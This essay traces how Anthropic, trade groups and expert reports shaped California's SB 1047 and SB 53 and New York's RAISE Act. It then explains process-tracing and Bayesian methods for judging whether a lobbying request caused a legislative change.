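Wiener had refused four of Anthropic's 15 requests in 2024, and SB 53 met three of those four. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents and did not require cloud providers to check their customers. The September text also excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk and had no catch-all category of harm, which together covered what Anthropic had asked for on military operations and vague definitions. SB 53 did not meet the fourth request, for narrower whistleblower protections, since employees could still report a substantial danger to the public.

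SB 53's enforcement rules also resemble the ones Anthropic proposed. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish its framework, misrepresenting it or not following it, but does not set standards for the framework's content.

However, SB 53 omits what Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal", making developers share liability if a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also has no equivalent of SB 1047's reasonable-care clause, which went some way towards this. Transformer notes that the governor's experts avoided serious discussion of liability, though published safety plans might still help courts decide what reasonable care means. The omission suggests that Wiener was not simply working through Anthropic's letter, since he dropped the part the company considered most important and which he had already partly accepted.

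The 15-day deadline is the best evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the company had asked for exactly 15 days. Wiener also had a precedent for keeping 72 hours, since New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act with that limit. The passages of the experts' report that Assembly staff quoted recommend mandatory incident reporting but give no deadline.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, so a drafter who wanted a deadline longer than 72 hours could have taken the number from there rather than from Anthropic's letter. Assembly staff named the Act as one of SB 53's inspirations, although they were discussing which developers to cover, not the deadline.

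The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers has a clearer history. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline and asked whether an effective response required faster reporting. Wiener then agreed to the 24-hour rule. The influence between the two states therefore went both ways, beginning with New York's bill.

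### What the trade groups asked for

A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote to Wiener on 12 July 2025 to oppose SB 53 unless he amended it. Its letter matches the September changes more closely than anything Anthropic wrote in 2024 does.

The coalition complained that the definition of catastrophic risk covered both "a single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the September text kept only the single incident. The coalition also wanted fewer overlapping definitions, and the drafters folded "dangerous capability" into catastrophic risk. It objected to letting the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, and the drafters instead gave the Department of Technology a purely advisory role. It asked that developers be able to rely on the model cards they already published, and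 the September text allowed this. It also suggested six exclusions from the definition of catastrophic risk, and the September text included three: publicly available information, harms to which the model made no material contribution, and federal operations.

That last match weakens the case for crediting Anthropic with the federal exclusion. The coalition and Anthropic had both asked for something like it, but the coalition asked two months before the change and Anthropic more than a year before.

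The September amendments to SB 53 took more protection from contractors than the coalition's letter had asked for. In 2024 Anthropic had mainly objected to imposing whistleblower duties on contractor companies, which it thought might include food vendors. SB 53's July text already placed its duties only on AI developers, but it protected contractors who worked for them by counting them as employees. The coalition objected that this definition might cause confusion about who was legally an employee, and suggested a new category of "covered person" that would include both employees and contractors. The September text instead created a "covered employee" category that left contractors out.

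The new definition also covered only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The coalition had worried that protecting everyone "involved with" such work would be too broad. This change also fits the coalition's letter better than Anthropic's.

Matching can go wrong here as well. In July another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, attacked SB 53's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The 8 July text had no such threshold, so the group was probably responding to an older version. A few days later Wiener agreed to limit the bill to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue. Both thresholds were $100 million, but the first was based on the cost of training a model rather than a company's revenue, and the group had not asked for either.

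Assembly staff noted that the revenue threshold matched the figure in Anthropic's own proposal for transparency rules, published on 7 July. They did not say that Anthropic had asked the committee for that figure. The trade coalition opposed any threshold based on a company's size and was still objecting in September.

Companies also pressed for changes outside these letters. Transformer reported that on 11 August Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they joined a parallel European or federal scheme. The September text moved slightly towards this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal standards that were at least as strict. Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom's tech ties with AI bill*, citing Politico, reports that the industry was partly responsible for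 another change, which reduced the detail developers had to disclose.

Wiener's office has confirmed who took part but not who asked for which changes. His communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. When reporters asked about individual edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Wiener said on 17 September, less than two weeks after the largest amendments, that he could not recall many of the details.

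### Audits and penalties

The 8 July text of SB 53 did not require audits. Privacy committee staff pointed out that the governor's experts had recommended independent assessments and that the RAISE Act required audits, and Wiener agreed to add a requirement starting in 2030. Each year, an outside auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge compliance.

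Staff justified the change by writing that a teacher would not let students "grade their own exams". The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2024 that technology companies should not grade their own homework. The similarity is weak evidence of the Institute's influence, because the comparison is very common and staff cited the governor's experts at length.

The deletion in late August is much harder to explain. The coalition's July letter could not have asked for it, because the coalition wrote four days before the hearing that added the audits. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the whole list of cuts to "opposition concerns" without saying whose. Commenters on the experts' draft report in March had warned of too few qualified auditors, but a start date of 2030 was supposed to deal with that. The Appropriations Committee decided through the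 suspense file, so there was no public debate.

The penalties changed in a more complicated way than the headline cut from $10 million to $1 million suggests. In July Wiener agreed to three levels:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that put nobody in danger
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both
- up to $1 million for a violation that was both, rising to $10 million for a repeat

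The September text replaced these with a single limit of $1 million and tied the amount to severity. The maximum for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, while the maximum for a first violation of that kind stayed the same. The maximum for an accidentally late report rose from $10,000 to $1 million, although a court would presumably impose much less. Developers also lost a 30-day period to correct a first minor violation without paying a penalty.

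The trade coalition had asked for 60 days to correct violations. In September it complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", so it apparently did not see the new system as a simple concession.

### What the working group and the veto explain

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

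The report is the best-documented source for SB 53's overall design. Assembly staff quoted it beside each main provision. The Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill with Encode and Economic Security California Action, made an unusually precise attribution in a letter that the Senate Rules Committee quotes. The group traced one numbered clause, which required developers to explain their reasons for releasing a model, to a particular sentence in the report. But the clause was no longer in the bill by September, when Senate staff were still quoting the letter.

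The report's influence cannot explain several other features of the final text. The report supported outside assessment, which the legislature removed from the bill. It suggested that lawmakers consider broader whistleblower protection, while the September amendments excluded contractors. It cautioned against thresholds based on company size, but SB 53 adopted one. On each of these points, the preferences of legislators or someone else must have mattered more than the report's advice.

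Wiener also had a political reason to follow the report closely, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto recommendations from experts he had chosen. The experts did not endorse any bill, so Wiener and the sponsors could still choose which recommendations to use and how to write them into the bill.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 helps explain why SB 53 required less of developers, but it explains the bill's scope less well. Newsom had objected to regulating models by their size and cost, yet SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue threshold. His office joined the negotiations over SB 53, and his stated objections may not have been the ones that mattered most there.

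Companies' existing practices are another common source. According to a release from the California State Senate, SB 53 "codifies" safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Anthropic's support for publishing safety plans is therefore weak evidence that it put that requirement in the bill, since Wiener could have copied what several companies were doing.

None of this explains CalCompute, which predates both the veto and Anthropic's letter and was in SB 53 before the Assembly added the transparency rules. In their letter, the sponsors matched four other parts of the bill to recommendations from the report, but they based the case for CalCompute on a similar project in New York. CalCompute most likely survived because Wiener and one of his sponsors had wanted it all along. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and Nathan Calvin, who had worked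 on SB 1047 for the third sponsor, had moved to Encode. With so many of the same people involved, they very likely reused some of the old text.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the same computing and cost thresholds as SB 1047. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those figures are 10 and 30 percent of the $100 million cost threshold, the same percentages that SB 1047 had applied to a model's computing cost. New York's drafters may have converted the percentages into dollars, but they could also have chosen these round numbers independently.

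The July analysis of SB 53 also describes the RAISE Act as requiring audits and protecting contractors who report problems. New York gives successive prints of a bill different letters, and the footnote in that analysis links to print A. A researcher relying on the comparison would first need to check those two provisions in the print that passed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass changes they had already agreed on, known in New York as "chapter amendments". In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI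 Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amended act as the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The March text is therefore the relevant one for comparison with California's law, because it replaced much of what Hochul signed in December.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from SB 53 and adopted California's rule on which models the law covers. The main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Both figures date from the last weeks of negotiation over SB 53, so whoever secured them in California also shaped New York's law, perhaps without contacting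 anyone in Albany.

New York's law borrowed heavily from California's but differed in places. It gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, whereas California had taken a similar power away from its Attorney General. Hochul's office also announced at the signing that developers would still have to report incidents within 72 hours, a deadline Anthropic had disliked in 2024.

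One of the agreed changes may trace back to a request that failed in California. The trade coalition had wanted SB 53 to make clear that developers were not responsible for models that "unaffiliated" parties had substantially modified, and it was still asking in September. Hochul's agreement, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party". This is less than the coalition wanted, but it addresses the same problem in similar words. However, "unaffiliated third party" is a stock legal phrase, so the wording alone doesn't show that the coalition or its members took the request to New York.

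Little public evidence shows who asked Hochul to follow California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes a negotiation between her and the legislators who sponsored the bill. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, which sponsors who wanted stronger rules resisted. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had backed a campaign for a veto, but that doesn't show they proposed California's text as the alternative. Hochul may have wanted consistent rules for companies operating in both states, and the sponsors may have preferred a weaker law to a veto.

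### Reuse in other bills of 2026

New York's 2026 amendments reuse SB 53's definitions, which is well documented because several law firms compared the two laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that New York's law closely tracks California's in many respects, with a few important differences. A shared threshold of 10^26 operations would not be enough to show that a bill in Congress or another state also drew on SB 53, because President Biden's executive order used that threshold before either state did.

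A bill that combined several of SB 53's less obvious choices would be better evidence of borrowing. These include the term "large frontier developer", the $500 million revenue threshold, and a definition of catastrophic risk that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even then, the drafters might have taken all three from New York's law. Differences between the two laws could help identify which text they used. For example, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would suggest California's, and a 72-hour deadline would suggest New York's.

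## Testing whether a request caused a change

Letters, text-matching software and lobbying reports can show that an organisation wanted a change, asked for it in time and later got it. They can't show that the bill would have stayed the same if the organisation hadn't asked. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a method. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, quotes a lobbyist who compared the task to "searching for a black cat in the coal bin at midnight", but Dür thinks the difficulty is easy to exaggerate.

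### Three approaches

Dür sorts existing studies into three approaches: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment.

Process tracing means reconstructing the steps between a request and a decision. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, what it did to get it, which decision-makers it could reach and how they responded. The researcher then checks how much of the request ended up in the result and whether the group was satisfied. Maria Green Cowles used this approach to argue that a business group, the European Round Table of Industrialists, helped bring about the Single European Act in the 1980s. She relied on the group's access to leaders, the overlap between its ideas and their decisions, and the timing.

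Process tracing lets a researcher consider most of the rival explanations for a single decision and ask the people involved awkward questions. But the evidence nearly always has gaps, because much lobbying happens in private. A strict researcher may treat a gap as a sign that there was no influence, so Dür expects the method to underestimate influence. It also lacks an agreed standard for judging influence. One case study found that an oil companies' forum had fended off a European compensation fund for oil pollution, which it vehemently opposed, yet concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group should count as influential if it gets what it wants.

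Researchers measure attributed influence by surveying the groups themselves, their rivals or outside experts about who had influence. This is fairly simple and can cover private channels as well as public ones. However, it measures reputations. In European trade policy, business lobbyists and campaign groups each complained about the other's power. Experts may just repeat earlier studies, or the common belief that big companies are powerful. The news reports crediting Anthropic with the August amendments to SB 1047 are an informal version of this method and share its weaknesses.

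The scoring of Anthropic's 15 requests uses preference attainment. This approach works even when all the lobbying was secret, and researchers can apply it to many decisions at once, so that some of their errors cancel out. Dür expects it to overestimate influence, because a group gets credit whenever its wishes happen to coincide with the decision-maker's. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz reduced this problem by measuring how far a government ministry's position was from a group's ideal at the start and at the end, and counting the difference as influence. But if a ministry had already allowed for the group's wishes in its opening position, it would not move, and the group would score zero.

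Success rates also don't measure how much each request mattered to the group that made it. A group that wins only 20 percent of its requests may have won all the ones it cared about.

Dür mainly recommends combining methods, since process tracing probably underestimates influence and preference attainment probably overestimates it. He admits that researchers then have a problem when the methods disagree. For a single bill, it is sensible to use matches to find plausible claims and process tracing to test them.

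### Four kinds of test

Process tracers often grade evidence by how much finding it would strengthen a claim and how much failing to find it would weaken the claim. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four such tests, which the table illustrates with invented examples for the claim that a company got a reporting deadline extended.

| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If it fails |
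|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company lobbied on the bill that quarter | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The company asked before the drafters made the change | Still possible, not confirmed | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | An aide's email agrees to the extension in return for the company's support | Confirmed | Somewhat weakened |
| Doubly decisive | The office's complete file on the clause contains one request, and a note accepting it | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

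Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. For example, the claim that a company's letter caused an amendment fails the hoop test if the letter is dated after the amendment. But the company may have telephoned a month earlier, so the late date only weakens the claim that the company caused the change.

### How much a match should change someone's mind

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider the four labels unnecessary, because evidence always supports a claim by degree. They use Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is:

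posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely the claim was, compared with a rival, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. Failing a hoop test gives a likelihood ratio close to zero, and finding smoking-gun evidence gives a very high one.

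How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on the rival explanation, so Fairfield and Charman insist on naming a concrete rival instead of "the claim is false". Suppose police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have taken the glove and planted it.

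This example applies the method to a bill, using invented numbers. A company writes to the bill's author asking for a longer deadline. Before seeing the final text, a researcher gives the letter a 20 percent chance of persuading the author, so the prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the letter succeeds, the author extends the deadline. If it doesn't, there is a 10 percent chance that the author extends the deadline for another reason.

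The researcher then sees that the deadline has changed. The likelihood ratio is 100 percent divided by 10 percent, or 10, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. That is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71 percent.

Now suppose five companies asked for the same extension, and each letter independently had a 20 percent chance of persuading the author. If the first company's letter failed, the deadline would stay the same only if the other four letters also failed and the author had no other reason to change it. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 37 percent, so the deadline had a 63 percent chance of changing even if the first company's letter failed. The likelihood ratio is now 100 ÷ 63, or about 1.6, and the posterior odds are about 0.40, a probability of 28 percent.

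A company influenced the text only if the text would have been different without the company, which is a stricter standard than persuading the author. If two letters were each enough to persuade the author, removing one of them would not have changed the text. The last row of the table applies this stricter standard.

| | Only this company asked | Five companies asked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that its letter would persuade the author, before seeing the text | 20% | 20% |
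| Chance of the change if its letter failed | 10% | 63% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.6 |
| Chance that its letter persuaded the author, after seeing the change | 71% | 28% |
| Chance that the change depended on its letter | 64% | 10% |

With five letters, the match is very weak evidence of any one company's influence but strong evidence of the group's. On the same assumptions, there is an 86 percent chance that the author would have left the deadline alone if none of the five had written. A researcher may therefore have good evidence that industry got the deadline extended, but not that a particular company did.

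A distinctive detail can strengthen the narrower claim. Suppose that only the first company suggested 17 days, and the bill says 17 days. If that number had an 80 percent chance of appearing if the company's letter persuaded the author and a 10 percent chance otherwise, the new likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds of 0.40 by 8 gives a probability of about 76 percent that the letter persuaded the author. The researcher has to calculate the second ratio taking the first piece of evidence as given, to avoid counting the same match twice.

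These results depend on the starting assumptions. If the researcher had given the first letter a 50 percent chance, the match would have raised it to 91 percent when only that company asked and to 61 percent when five did. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own. They concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". Other political scientists have questioned whether the method is worth the trouble, and *Understanding Bayesianism* responds to such doubts. In a dispute about an amendment, the method is probably most useful for making people say where they disagree. Two researchers may agree that a company asked for a change but differ widely on how likely the change was without the request.

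### How the inference goes wrong

When several organisations make similar requests, researchers learn most from where the requests differ. If a trade association wanted a duty deleted and a company wanted it softened, the final wording can help show which of them influenced the text. It also helps to know whether the bill's author made the change before some of the organisations had written.

A change may already be under way when the request arrives. In the example, if the author had promised to revisit the deadline and had a 50 percent chance of extending it without the request, the likelihood ratio for a lone request would fall from 10 to 2, and the posterior probability from 71 to 33 percent. Earlier drafts and the date on which the author's office asked the Legislative Counsel for new wording would help show whether the change came first. For SB 1047, the list of Wiener's June promises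 provides some evidence of which changes were already planned.

Authors also change bills to head off objections that nobody has yet made. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform. The lobbies may then have little to do, and someone counting their meetings would conclude that they were weak. Politicians may also go easy on an industry because they worry that it will invest elsewhere, even if no company has threatened to. An author who fears a veto has the same reason to soften a bill in advance. The best evidence would be staff memos about likely reactions, or drafts written before the bill was introduced. Comparing an author's bills before and after a veto can also help, but in Wiener's case the governor's expert report came between the two, so the comparison can't isolate the veto's effect.

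Process tracing underestimates influence when private lobbying leaves gaps in the record. Officials' calendars, visitor logs, released emails and interviews with former aides who no longer have a stake in the outcome can fill some of these gaps. Until someone has looked for such records, the lack of a documented meeting is weak evidence that no meeting took place.

Companies also use public letters to bargain. A company that would be happy with seven days may ask for 15, and a researcher who codes the resulting seven days as a partial success will underrate the company's success. Another company may pad its list with changes it already expects, which makes it look more successful than it was. Anthropic promised its support only for a complete set of changes, but it became more favorable to SB 1047 after getting about half of what it asked for, so some of its requests must have mattered less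 to it than others. A company's internal rankings would show which requests mattered most, and the complaints it still makes after the text has changed also show this to some extent.

Scores based on distance have a related bias against groups with extreme demands. A group may move a decision a long way towards its position and still be further from the result than a moderate group that did nothing. Dür suggests this bias is one reason why one scoring of the 1992 climate treaty negotiations gave the United States much less influence than the European Union or Japan.

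The hardest cases are proposals that never reach the text. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has two faces, winning decisions and keeping issues from coming up for decision. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June 2024 that SB 1047 did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". Comparing the bill's versions can't reveal whether somebody had talked Wiener out of one. Its absence doesn't show that anyone did, since most conceivable rules are missing from a bill because nobody pressed for them. A researcher would need evidence that someone proposed licences and that someone else stopped them, for example in an unpublished draft, a campaign group's early wish list or the recollections of people involved.

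Defensive lobbying is hard to detect for the same reason. SB 1047 was weaker in August than in July, but its sponsors may have prevented a much weaker bill. Drafts that Wiener rejected for the August amendments would show whether they did.

### Two claims about SB 1047

Anthropic asked Wiener to abolish the Frontier Model Division, and he did. The Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory audits, and the Assembly's privacy committee later added them. The table shows a grade for each claim that a request caused the change.

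| Test | Anthropic and the Division | Future of Life Institute and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the request came first | Pass | Pass |
| Hoop: the people who made the change could have known of it | Pass: addressed to the Appropriations chair and copied to Wiener | Probable pass: Assembly staff used the Senate analysis that quoted the letter |
| Hoop: nobody had already decided on the change | Pass, on the public record | Pass, on the public record |
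| Straw in the wind: the official explanation fits the request | Only loosely | No source credited |
| Smoking gun: the text contains a detail that only this actor proposed | Fail | Fail |
| Smoking gun: a participant or document ties the request to the change | Fail: Wiener credited Anthropic, but not for this change | Fail |
| Doubly decisive | No such evidence | No such evidence |

The timing supports the claim about Anthropic. In June both the privacy committee and Wiener were still making plans for the Division. The reversal came between 3 July and 15 August, and Anthropic sent its letter on 23 July, offering support in return for amendments. An earlier draft of the amendments that already omitted the Division would disprove the claim about the letter, but no such draft is public.

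The reasons given for removing the Division match less closely. Calvin attributed its removal to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead", while Anthropic objected mainly to the Division's discretion in its letter. Anthropic feared that officials with a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models might act unpredictably or follow a political agenda. It also argued that the Division would have nothing to do once the state stopped enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred.

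Wiener's solution fits a complaint about overhead better than one about official discretion. He kept the board and moved the Division's main responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency, so officials still had a good deal of discretion over companies. Calvin had reasons to play down a deal with one company, but the amendments are consistent with his explanation.

Cost is a rival explanation, because the changes came out of the Appropriations Committee. That explanation is weaker if, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said, the Division could have charged fees to cover its reasonable costs. Still, the fees might not have covered the expense of setting up the Division, and legislators may dislike new offices.

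The transfer of the threshold power to the Government Operations Agency is only weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, even though Anthropic had suggested it. The Division was already part of that agency, so anyone who abolished it would probably have moved its work there.

Anthropic wrote that "many stakeholders" shared its worry about the Division, so this claim is closer to the example with five letters than to the one with a single letter. The explanations also don't exclude each other. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier points to later work showing that rival causes can operate together. Fairfield and Charman would split the possibilities into separate hypotheses, such as "mainly Anthropic", "mainly other critics" and "both about equally". Anthropic's letter probably contributed to the decision, given its timing, the offer of support and Wiener's public thanks, but no public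 evidence shows that the Division would have survived without the letter.

The case that the Future of Life Institute's letter caused a change is weaker. Wiener's April amendments left audits voluntary despite the Institute's request, so if the letter had an effect, it influenced different people two months later. The Institute also had less to bargain with than Anthropic because it already supported the bill.

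The best evidence of the Institute's influence is that committee staff quoted its letter, but officials often quote requests that they don't act on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Legislative staff have less need to do that, so a quotation in a committee analysis may be somewhat stronger evidence, though it still shows only that staff paid attention to a request, not that they agreed with it.

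Assembly staff had also seen a new open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, which they quoted at the start of their June analysis. The employees warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The quoted passage does not ask for audits, but it argues for outside checks at least as forcefully as the Institute had. The Senate staff's own suggestion of compulsory audits also appeared next to the Institute's, and a reader who came to favour audits might not have known which of the two had been persuasive. Interviewing the consultant who drafted the June amendments would probably be the quickest way to find out what influenced them.

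### Research on how AI companies influence policy

Most research on AI companies and policy is about regulatory capture, which is broader than influence over a clause. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. To show capture, a researcher who had proved that Anthropic ended the Frontier Model Division would still have to argue that the public was worse off without the office.

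Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, counting one group interview as a single expert. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them European. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
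|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, although the economist George Stigler's classic theory of capture is about established firms doing that. Several thought that companies set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which lawmakers then treat as the natural starting point. SB 1047's requirement for a safety and security protocol could plausibly have come about this way, without any company sending a letter to ask for it.

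In Dür's terms, this is a study of attributed influence. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample was not random, the table may have prompted some answers, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution readers against drawing that conclusion. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might well have disagreed about which outcomes would count as capture. The interviews are most useful as a checklist of channels for someone investigating a particular bill.

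Newer studies use documents instead of experts' impressions. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles from around the time of four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape the debate, often by saying that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or contentious readings of existing law.

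News coverage of summits will include many public arguments by companies and few private meetings, so those frequencies partly reflect what journalists can see. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it does not measure the extent of capture, but they still call on policymakers to treat the extent and breadth of capture as an emergency. They may be right about the danger, but counting instances in articles chosen for this purpose can't establish how large it is.

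Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, a process called information capture. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. Among comments of the same length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, the opposite of what information capture would predict. Trade associations also cited more sources than individual companies, especially laws and government documents, so companies may be leaving some of the citing to them.

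Tran and colleagues provide good evidence of what companies put in writing, but they don't measure what regulators did with it. They limit their conclusion to public comments because a company that sends a thin comment may supply its expertise in meetings instead.

None of these studies traces requests into the wording of a law. Doing that for even one bill takes a lot of work, and researchers tend to choose famous bills such as SB 1047, where many organisations wanted the same things and the bill's author had reasons to please several of them. Dür recommends picking issues at random. A random sample of AI bills would include many obscure ones on which only one organisation wrote a letter. For those bills, a match between the letter and the text would be much stronger evidence that the request caused the change.
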